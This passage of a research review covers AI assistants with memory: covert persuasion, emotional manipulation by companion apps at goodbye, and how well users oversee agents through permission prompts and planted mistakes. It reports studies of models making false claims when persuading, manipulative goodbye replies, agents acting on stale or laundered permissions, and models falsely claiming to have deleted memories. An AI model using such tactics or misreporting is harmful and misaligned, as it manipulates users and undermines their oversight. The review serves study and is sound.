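Tailoring had a small effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64 points), increasing persuasion by about 5%. No method of tailoring added more than one point. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasion, about eight times the average effect of tailoring.

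Models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A dishonest persuader might therefore gain more from making many plausible claims than from knowing personal details about the listener.

Personalization might still strengthen other methods. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), a model that only personalized its side of a debate was less persuasive than a written argument, but a system that combined personalization with what the paper's title calls fabricated statistics was consistently more persuasive.

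### Why the comparison group matters

An experiment can make tailoring look powerful if nobody receives an untailored message. Suppose that researchers compare people who talk to a tailored chatbot with people who talk to none. The difference between them has two parts:

tailored − no message = (tailored − untailored) + (untailored − no message).

Based on averages from the British experiments, the tailored chatbot's effect of 8.93 points consists of 8.5 points that an untailored chatbot would also produce and 0.43 points added by tailoring. Researchers who had no untailored chatbot for comparison might credit tailoring with all 8.93 points, although about 95% of the effect would have occurred without it.

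Yazan and colleagues describe three experiments in which Lin and colleagues had chatbots tailor political arguments to people's stated preferences. A later analysis identified personalization as the most effective strategy, but when Lin and colleagues added a group without personalized answers in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference.

Comparing a message that matches the user with one written for somebody else causes a different problem:

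matched − mismatched = (matched − untailored) + (untailored − mismatched).

The first three studies by Matz and colleagues compared ads that matched people's personalities with ads that didn't, so they can't show how much a company would gain by replacing a generic ad with a tailored one. If extraverts rated an ad written for extraverts at 5.2 out of 7, a generic ad at 5.1 and an ad written for introverts at 4.5, the matched ad would beat the mismatched one by 0.7 points but the generic one by only 0.1. The other 0.6 points would come from showing people an ad that doesn't suit them. The fourth study did include generic ads.

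### Would a memory contain better material?

Age and party affiliation describe a person only crudely, so tests that use them may underestimate what an assistant could do with years of conversations. Teeny and Matz objected similarly to Hackenburg and Margetts's 2024 experiment, arguing that researchers should not expect tailoring to simple demographics to work, but that tailoring to richer psychological information might.

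In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that future models and richer data could make tailoring more effective. But they pointed out that demographics and party affiliation strongly shape political attitudes and are the data campaigns can actually obtain. They also noted that they had measured changes in attitude, which several of the studies cited against them had not.

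The availability argument is weaker for an assistant with memory, because users give it psychological information that campaigns lack. Dash and colleagues found psychological information, broadly defined, in about half of the ChatGPT memory entries they examined.

On the other hand, the later British experiments gave models people's own reasons for their opinions, which are more revealing than demographics. Tailoring to those reasons added less than a point. More details about the rest of someone's life may do little to change her mind about an unrelated policy.

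Knowing the user could matter more for personal decisions than for political opinions. In the British advice trial, personal information made people slightly more likely to report following GPT-4o's advice. That advice was meant to help, but a manipulator could use the same information to make harmful advice seem suited to the user's circumstances. The political experiments did not test this.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

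Experiments on political persuasion usually pay people to discuss a chosen subject. To influence someone covertly, an assistant has to wait for the subject to come up, but it can try again the next day. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether many small attempts add up.

The researchers built a chatbot with features like those of commercial assistants and had American voters use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For 1,422 people, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and the researchers assigned 632 of those people to also have one conversation,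 during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. About 81% of the 632 took the survey.

The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. When the researchers treated a question about monthly payments of $1,500 as a yes-or-no vote, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point and one open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift was not statistically significant on its own (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7).

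Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of that group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who received the arguments because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open group.

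The experiment did not test memory. The paper describes no feature that carried what users said from one conversation into the next. People who already used an assistant could bring a "handoff document" in which that assistant described their preferences and history, and the new chatbot received it with its instructions. However, the researchers did not vary who had such a document or tell the chatbot to use it for persuasion. The hidden instructions used one personal fact, the user's existing opinion, and only to decide which side to argue.

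The results give some reason to doubt that covert political influence builds up steadily. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for covert arguments received more than twice as many as people with few openings, but they were no more persuaded. Still, even the group with more openings averaged fewer than two such conversations.

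Influence may also fade between attempts. In an earlier pilot by Velez and colleagues, a one-sided chatbot shifted opinions about social media by 0.17 standard deviations. The shift fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine, shrinking by roughly a sixth each week.

Suppose that each covert remark shifts opinion by 0.05 standard deviations and that a sixth of the accumulated shift disappears every week. With one remark every four weeks, the total stays below about 0.10 however long the user keeps the assistant. With one remark a week, it can reach 0.30. After the first few months, how often a subject comes up therefore matters more than how long the user has had the assistant. Few people discuss basic income every week, but many discuss food, money or their partner, so slow influence could be stronger on those subjects.

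A company would also risk annoying its users. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it after the study. But their trust in it did not fall, and they used it about as much as other participants during the eight weeks. Some may have noticed the persuasion only because the consent form had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information.

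### Choosing the moment

If influence fades, a remark made just before a decision should affect it more than the same remark made a month earlier. In the covert study, the estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had discussed a suitable subject within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. The researchers caution that these groups may have differed in other ways, since people chose what to talk about.

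An assistant with memory could know when a user plans to choose a mortgage and when she is likely to be vulnerable. The ChatGPT memories described earlier included one user's fears about a career and another's difficulty in reaching a doctor. A considerate adviser would be more careful with such users, but a manipulator could use the information to sell them an expensive course or an unnecessary supplement.

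The persuasion experiments can't show how well an assistant could use a user's history to time its persuasion, because the researchers decided when the persuasive conversations took place or waited for a subject to come up. To find out, they would have to compare the effect of the same message at moments chosen from a user's history and at random moments. The messages would need to be harmless, since exploiting users' real distress to measure the effect would be unethical.

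### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps already time emotional appeals, although they need no memory to do it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand.

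In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to goodbyes used emotional manipulation. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, produced no such replies. The 37.4% figure excludes Flourish and covers 1,000 goodbyes, and a language model wrote the user's side of the conversations. The paper's summary, however, applies the figure to all 1,200 goodbyes and calls them real.

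De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics worked by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive a randomly chosen reply. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read the same manipulative replies, or a plain acknowledgment, from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

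| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
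| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper reports that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times, but almost everyone in the comparison group left immediately. Even the most effective reply kept people less than 90 seconds longer. People spent some of that time trying to leave politely. In a sample of those who replied, 75% said again that they were leaving.

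The hint about one more thing kept people in the conversation by making them curious, while other replies provoked brief, angry responses. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt did not explain the effect of any reply either, perhaps because people had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier.

These results are evidence about manipulation, but they don't show whether a companion app can use a bond as leverage. The researchers tested the apps with new accounts or fresh conversations, so there was no shared history to exploit. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint about one more thing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. But ten extra minutes is too short to build a relationship, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year might respond differently to "I need you".

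Memory could make an assistant's hooks more specific. "Before you go, I thought of something about your sister" might arouse more curiosity than a generic hint and would be harder to recognize as a trick. But a user's bond with the assistant may not depend much on memory. In the month-long British trial, a warm manner affected how people felt about the model much more than memory did, so a company could gain leverage over users without storing anything about them.

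Fear of losing customers should discourage companies from using the crudest tactics. The begging and grabbing replies made people much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint about one more thing kept people talking longest and had no detectable effect on whether they intended to stop using the app, so a company that dropped only the tactics its users complained about might keep the most effective one.

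### Advertising and what the user doesn't see

Companies profit from longer conversations through means such as subscriptions, paid extras and advertising. The companion apps PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried ads at the time of the goodbye study. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies, but Chai had the lowest of the five, so ads alone do not explain which apps used the tactics.

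Companies that run general assistants now have a similar incentive. According to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), OpenAI's advertising pilot passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks of launching. The revenue is evidence of a motive to manipulate users, but it doesn't show that manipulation has occurred. A clearly labeled hotel ad is open persuasion, even if the assistant chose it because it remembered that the user was planning a trip. The assistant would be manipulating the user if the advertiser's money secretly determined which hotels it mentioned in its ordinary answer.

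An assistant can influence people by selecting what information to present, without making an argument they might recognize. The social media pilot by Velez and colleagues compared a chatbot that presented benefits and harms with one that emphasized benefits, did not volunteer harms, and steered its web searches toward favorable sources. After the researchers paid people to discuss the subject, users of the one-sided version were less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this was still true eight weeks later.

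The pilot shows that a one-sided selection can mislead people about what experts think, at least when they discuss the subject at length, but it does not show that memory makes this easier. An assistant with memory could leave out different facts for different people. For example, it could omit the cheaper hotel when answering a user who rarely compares prices. Checking the answer might not help that user, because everything the assistant said about the expensive hotel could be true.

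News may be especially open to this kind of influence. In interviews described by CJR, all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased. Memory can lead a model to mirror a user's politics, but according to CJR, no study has directly tested how personalization changes the news and sources people see. Outsiders may also tamper with stored memories to make an assistant favor their products or websites.

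Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could detect it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes. Memory makes this harder because two users who ask the same question may receive different answers for good reasons, and an auditor with a new account would not see an answer that depends on months of someone else's conversations.

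## What happens to human oversight when users come to trust an assistant?

Outside auditors see few of the conversations in which an assistant misleads someone or makes a mistake, so the user is often the only person who can notice. For an individual user, human oversight means understanding enough of what the assistant is doing to correct or stop it. It includes approving or refusing the assistant's actions, noticing errors in its work, and keeping her own judgment in personal decisions.

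Approving an assistant's actions matters more now that many assistants work as agents. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and use of tools. For example, an agent given photos of receipts from a business trip can read each one, categorize the expense and submit it through the company's system. A chatbot's mistake does no damage until someone acts on it, but an agent can send an email or delete a file itself.

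### Approving an agent's actions

Users of Claude's apps can choose to always allow an action, block it, or have Claude ask first. Someone might let Claude read her calendar freely but have it ask before sending an invitation.

A permission prompt helps only if the user can recognize a bad request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the file contains. Among 290 reports of agents mishandling files, the paper found problems with user review in 105. Most of these involved users who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make the consequences clear.

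*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes cases where the prompt can't contain the information the user needs. For instance, copying a client list into a folder is harmless unless the agent made that folder public ten steps earlier.

Users also get tired of approval prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person has to pursue her own goal, grant permissions, and judge whether each step is accurate and safe. After many prompts, people may stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem researchers call approval fatigue.

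*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, but 76.6% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete something or gain higher privileges. People may be relaxing mainly about routine requests, though they may overestimate how carefully they read the risky ones.

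### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared the behavior of people with different levels of experience using Claude Code, the company's programming agent. All of them had signed up after September 19, 2025. With full auto-approval, Claude works without asking permission for each action. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

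| Measure | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, oversight has become more selective, and users may be focusing their attention where it is more useful. Stepping in late is also often good enough, because most actions can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible in a separate sample from agents built on its models.

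The same figures could also reflect weaker oversight. A user who turns on auto-approval may go and do something else, and she can't interrupt a mistake that she isn't watching for. Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In a sample that Claude classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

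Users who turn off permission prompts also lose chances to refuse. Anthropic later reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If a turn contains ten prompts and each has an independent 3% chance of refusal, the user refuses at least one in about 26% of turns (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If the interruption count leaves out refusals, turning off prompts could remove more interventions than the four extra interruptions per 100 turns add. But many of those refusals might be trivial.

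The interruption rate isn't enough to answer the question, as this hypothetical example shows. Each user below has 1,000 turns, and Claude makes a serious mistake in 100 of them.

| | New user | Experienced, more selective | Experienced, less attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Interruptions that stop a serious mistake | 30 | 70 | 15 |
| Interruptions for other reasons | 20 | 20 | 75 |
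| Share of serious mistakes stopped | 30% | 70% | 15% |

Both experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, but one catches more than twice as many mistakes as the newcomer, and the other catches half as many. Anthropic's averages also don't show whether the people who turned on auto-approval were the ones who interrupted more.

### Why the trend says little about memory

Anthropic did not compare Claude Code users with and without memory, and things other than memory could have produced the trend. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so new users who already wanted more automation would have looked cautious until they found the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

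The experienced users were unusual, since reaching 750 sessions between September 19 and the study's publication on February 18 required an average of about five a day. Like long-term users of companion apps, they may have viewed the product more favorably from the start.

Claude Code also improved during those months. Among Anthropic's staff, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Users who supervise an agent less closely as it improves may be responding sensibly.

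The product has since changed too much for anyone to simply assume the trend has continued. On August 14, new sessions on most individual and team plans began using an automated check in place of most permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A new user who approves nothing by hand may now simply have kept the default settings.

### Do users catch planted mistakes?

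A better way to measure oversight is to plant a mistake and see who catches it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

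That decline resembles the complacency of people in the flight simulation. It may partly reflect differences between testers, since people who answered 50 prompts might have been faster and less careful from the start. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, and Anthropic was using the results to argue for its automated check. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

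Users pay more attention to some decisions than to others. They refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Users can more easily compare a plan with what they wanted, though they probably reject many plans out of preference rather than because they found an error.

Mistakes in finished work can be harder to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results.

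In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but only 35 of those efforts produced evidence that could reveal the defect. For example, entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the billing program's mistake, but rerunning the program's example would not. In five cases, participants produced the revealing evidence but misread it. Participants rated their certainty at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong.

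Participants with more experience of agents were not detectably better at fixing the defects, but those who rated themselves better at Python were. The success rate was 16.7% for beginners, 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones. Knowledge of the subject may therefore help more than experience with the tool. With only 36 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience with agents, so it doesn't rule out the idea that experienced users develop better instincts for when to step in.

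People may pay closer attention only briefly after seeing the agent fail. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

### How memory could help or harm oversight

An agent with memory might need less correction. A programmer who has explained how her company names its files shouldn't have to interrupt the agent to explain it again. Since missing context and corrections accounted for the largest share of interruptions in Anthropic's sample, memory could reduce interruptions without weakening oversight. If the agent asks fewer trivial questions, users might also have more attention for important ones.

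Memory can also preserve limits a user has set for an agent, such as "never touch the customer database". But a remembered limit offers less protection than a permission setting, because software outside the model can enforce a setting, while a memory is only text that the model may misinterpret or never receive. A user who has stated a limit once may wrongly assume that the agent can't cross it.

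*STALE* (2026) provides 400 test cases for detecting when outdated facts about a user continue to influence an assistant. For example, an agent might book a flight from a city where the user no longer lives. If she trusts the agent to have her current details, she may not check the booking.

Permissions can become outdated too. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over time, uses the term "privilege drift" for a permission that silently broadens from one purpose to another. For example, a user might let an agent delete duplicate photos in June, and in November the agent might treat that as permission to delete similar-looking scans of receipts. Only 72 of the 435 works in the survey dealt with what an agent is authorized to do.

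An agent may also remember a permission but forget that the user withdrew it. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes how errors in an agent's own memory can give it authority that the user never granted or has since revoked. Forgetting a valid permission makes the agent refuse a legitimate request, which is usually less dangerous.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines the risk that an agent can weaken oversight by relying on a past approval, even a correctly recorded one, instead of asking again. If no prompt appears, even an attentive user has no chance to refuse. Salerno and colleagues warn against inferring lasting preferences from repeated approvals, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue or haste, and a system that learned from those clicks would treat them as standing permission.

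Finally, memory could produce mistakes that match what the user already believes. If a programmer once wrongly told the agent that her sales figures already exclude refunds, it might write a billing program that ignores refunds. She would have little reason to test a refund, because the program would do what she expects. Experiments on sycophancy show that stored beliefs can mislead models in this way, but the studies of planted mistakes did not test whether users miss such mistakes more often than other mistakes.

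### Handing over personal decisions

An assistant shows no permission prompt when a user asks whether to leave her partner, and its advice has no hidden defect that a test could reveal. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that people were giving up their own judgment in such conversations. They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

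Suppose a user asks whether her partner is manipulative. The assistant could distort her view of reality by confirming her suspicion without question. It could distort her value judgment by telling her to put self-protection before communication, when she cares more about communication. It could distort her actions by writing an angry message that she sends unchanged, even though it doesn't express what she wants to say. Taking advice is not disempowering in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors.

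The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these distortions. They analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

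| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at the rate found for beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of them. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

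Sharma and colleagues also rated four conditions they expected to make disempowerment more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe attachment appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe reliance on the assistant for daily functioning in 1 in 2,500, and severe authority projection in 1 in 3,900. Authority projection means treating the AI as a superior whose judgment outranks one's own. Some users called it "Master". Moderate or severe disempowerment potential generally became more common as each condition became more severe.

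Part of that pattern may come from the definitions. The researchers counted a user who routes many problems through the AI as moderately reliant, and one who hands over many decisions as having severe potential for distorted actions. These descriptions overlap, and the same model rated both from the same transcript. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale, "mild" is within one level of both "none" and "moderate". Someone in a crisis might also become attached to an assistant and ask it to make decisions without either causing the other.

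The study found some evidence of actual harm. About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. In some of these, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because many people would never return to the conversation to describe what happened.

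Users themselves usually asked for the verdicts and scripts, and they seldom pushed back. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average where people seemed to have acted against their values, but not where they had adopted false beliefs. Satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that users are still exercising their own judgment.

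The study can't show what memory contributed, because it examined each conversation separately. Many of the conversations probably took place without memory, which free users did not yet have. In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. That was months before individual subscribers got memory, so memory can't have started the rise. New models, changes in who left ratings and greater willingness to discuss personal problems are possible causes.

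Some strongly attached users kept their own "memory files" to preserve a companion's identity across sessions. In those cases, attachment may have led users to create the memory, rather than resulting from it. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that distortion could be less likely if a model remembers a user's values. It might remind someone tempted by a higher salary that she had wanted more time with her children. But if the stored value is outdated, or the assistant inferred it wrongly, she may defer to an inaccurate description of herself.

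### What would show that oversight still works?

To judge oversight on tasks with right and wrong answers, researchers need to know what share of planted mistakes users catch before harm occurs, and how often they stop harmless actions. If long-standing users caught at least as large a share of mistakes as new users while stopping fewer harmless actions, their oversight would have become more selective. It would have weakened if they caught a smaller share, no matter how often they interrupted the assistant.

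Researchers could give a random half of a group access to an agent six months before the rest, and turn memory on for a random half of each subgroup. Random assignment would avoid the selection problem in the Claude Code study, which would recur if researchers compared today's new and long-standing users. At the end, everyone would supervise the same version of the agent on the same kinds of task. Researchers would plant some mistakes unrelated to memory and others based on an outdated fact, an old permission or a user's mistaken belief. The agent would have to make the same memory-related mistakes whether a person had memory on or off, so that the two groups differed only in their experience of being remembered.

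Such a trial could detect a large decline fairly easily. Researchers would need about 100 people per group, with one planted mistake each, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 17% from one of 5%, the two rates in Anthropic's test. Distinguishing 14% from 11% would take about 1,900 people per group. Researchers would also have to plant mistakes sparingly and wait until the end to show participants their results. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 27.8% of hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, but several participants said the results had made them more suspicious.

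Personal decisions need a different test. Researchers could ask people to write down what matters to them and which way they are leaning, then have some consult an assistant with memory and others one without. Some months later, researchers could ask whether the decision still seems right and whether they can explain it in their own terms. A change of mind would not count as a failure, since it could be the result of good advice. More regret or more trouble explaining their choices among people whose assistant remembered them would be evidence that memory had weakened their judgment.

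## Which designs and laws address these risks?

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for another. A user can delete an embarrassing memory and still miss a wrong answer. A prompt to think first can help her notice the error, but it does not show her what the assistant has stored. Similarly, some laws cover any stored personal data, while others cover only manipulative systems or companion chatbots.

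### Seeing and deleting what is stored

ChatGPT lets users read a summary of what it remembers, correct it, or delete entries. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete it. OpenAI says that to remove a fact fully, users must delete the saved memory, the chat where they first shared it, and any copies in files or connected apps. If they turn memory off and then back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from their old chats.

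People may not find memory controls. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people a prototype assistant with conventional memory settings and asked them to manage information they did not want it to keep. Only three found the settings without help. Seven asked the assistant to forget the information, and two deleted the conversation.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) reports that current models fail to delete information on request, even when they claim to have forgotten it. Deletion is difficult partly because later messages depend on earlier ones. If a user mentions a pregnancy and the assistant plans meals around it, deleting the user's message leaves the meal plan, which still reveals the pregnancy. Ohrimenko's proposed system tracks which messages depend on which, so that it can remove them together.

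In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) measured how often requests to delete or change a fact in an agent's memory work. They gave the same agent five kinds of memory and made 100 deletion requests and 164 change requests. They also scored how completely and accurately the agent described its memories when asked.

| Memory system | Deletions that worked | Edits that worked | Score for describing its memories |
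|---|---|---|---|
| MilaMem (the researchers' prototype) | 47% | 3.1% | 82.6% |
| Letta | 19% | 3.7% | 65.9% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0% | 3.7% | 81.6% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 2.4% | 80.7% |
| Recent conversation kept word for word | 0% | 0.6% | 84.0% |

The zeros are partly due to the test's setup. Mem0 can delete a record by its ID, but the researchers' software did not use that function, and HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage only when given its exact text. The test did not include ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so it can't show how often their controls fail. It suggests that users should check the stored list themselves instead of relying on a chatbot's assurance.

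Temporary chats avoid the problem by creating no memories. In ChatGPT, the user decides at the start whether a temporary chat may draw on existing memories. Gemini and Claude have similar modes. But users have to choose this mode before they start, and they often don't know that a conversation will turn personal. A participant in Xu and colleagues' study described sharing things "in the heat of the moment".

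### Stopping a memory before it forms

Xu and colleagues built a system called FENCE to protect people who don't plan ahead. They collected from 146 people 179 cases of information that someone had shared with an AI and later wanted it to forget. They sorted these cases into 15 categories, including health and emotional vulnerability. FENCE keeps any conversation that touches a protected category out of memory, but the assistant can still use the information to answer the current question. All categories are protected by default, and users can change the selection or make an exception for a single chat.

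The 15 participants trusted FENCE more than the conventional settings (median rating 4 against 3) and felt they understood its memory better (4.5 against 3.5). FENCE did not significantly reduce their mental effort. One participant said it felt "much safer". That feeling could lead people to disclose more, so FENCE's mistakes matter. On test messages, FENCE's language model found 82% of the category matches that researchers had identified, but 32% of the matches it reported were wrong. Wrong matches would probably make up a larger share in ordinary use, because about four-fifths of the test messages were sensitive.

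Goel and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they added software that enforced users' rules about what to store. With enforcement, MilaMem later recalled at most 15.6% of the facts users had prohibited, whereas without it MilaMem could have recalled all of them. But enforcement also lost about 15.5% of the facts users had allowed.

Dash and colleagues propose intervening before the user sends a message. Their Attribution Shield predicts what the assistant might remember from the message, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a general question about strategies for quitting.

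They tested two versions of the tool on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94% of one version's rewordings and all of the other's revealed less about the user than the originals. Human annotators thought that 87% and 91%, respectively, preserved the usefulness of the reply. No users tried the tool, and the researchers did not check whether ChatGPT would still save a memory from the new wording. It might, since it sometimes infers more than a user has said. Rewording also makes the reply less useful if it removes details the question depends on, such as the symptoms of someone asking whether she might have diabetes.

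### Showing which memory shaped an answer

Users can't tell from a list of memories which one affected the advice they got. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), one participant complained that the system displayed a notice when it saved a memory but never showed which memories it had used. OpenAI announced a feature to address this on May 5, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Under some replies, ChatGPT now lists sources such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email. Users can open a source and, in some cases, correct it or mark it as irrelevant.

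The notice could help a user see that advice about flights is based on an old address. But OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of the information that influenced the reply. The notice also shows where a personal detail came from, not whether the advice is correct. None of these studies tested whether people read such notices or catch more mistakes because of them.

### Leaving memories out of an answer

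Over-personalization calls for a different remedy, because a memory can be accurate and still not belong in the answer. Hu and colleagues showed with their benchmark that memory makes models more likely to agree with users and to bring up irrelevant details. They also tested five ways to reduce the problem. Three had the model check whether the retrieved memories were relevant before it replied, and two condensed the memories.

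With GPT-4o-mini, the more effective methods improved scores for avoiding over-personalization by up to 20%, but reduced scores on a separate test of remembering long conversations by up to 8.5%. The methods that preserved recall improved avoidance scores by at most 6.7%. With every method, models still scored well below their performance without memory. For example, GPT-4o-mini with one memory system scored 40 out of 100 before any method was applied, compared with 83 without memory, so even a 20-point gain would close less than half the gap.

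Filtering for relevance is limited because a memory can closely match the topic of a question that isn't about the user. If someone who loves baking asks how commercial bakeries keep bread fresh, a filter may pass along her favorite recipes because they concern bread. Storing the assistant's corrections along with the user's mistakes, as in the summaries that Bensal and colleagues tested, may reduce sycophancy more than filtering does.

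Filters have had clearer success in protecting privacy. Goel and colleagues had a language model check each memory that MilaMem retrieved and withhold sensitive details unless the task clearly required them. The agent then disclosed something it shouldn't have in 31.8% of tasks, down from 57.6%, while the share of helpful answers fell from 74.9% to 70.1%. The share of answers that were both helpful and free of leaks rose from 30.9% to 46.0%.

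Withholding a sensitive memory can also do harm. *Remembering Is Not Enough* simulated 14,256 long series of conversations between a user and an assistant with memory, based on the chat histories of 22 people. In most of them, the simulated user had a crisis halfway through that involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The researchers checked whether the assistant's later advice suited the user's stage of recovery.

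In conversations about the crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's recommendations pushed the user toward a later stage of recovery than they had reached, compared with 2.3% in similar stretches of ordinary conversation. The assistant also often left out support that clinicians expected, most commonly following up or helping to plan next steps. When users did not bring the crisis up again, the assistant left out expected support in 59% of sessions for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety.

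A rule that hides every painful memory would make it harder to fix an assistant's failure to follow up on a crisis, because the assistant can't follow up on something it has forgotten. But raising the crisis unprompted might distress someone who wants to move on. The study does not establish which approach is better. It did not compare assistants with and without memory, and language models simulated the users and made most of the judgments.

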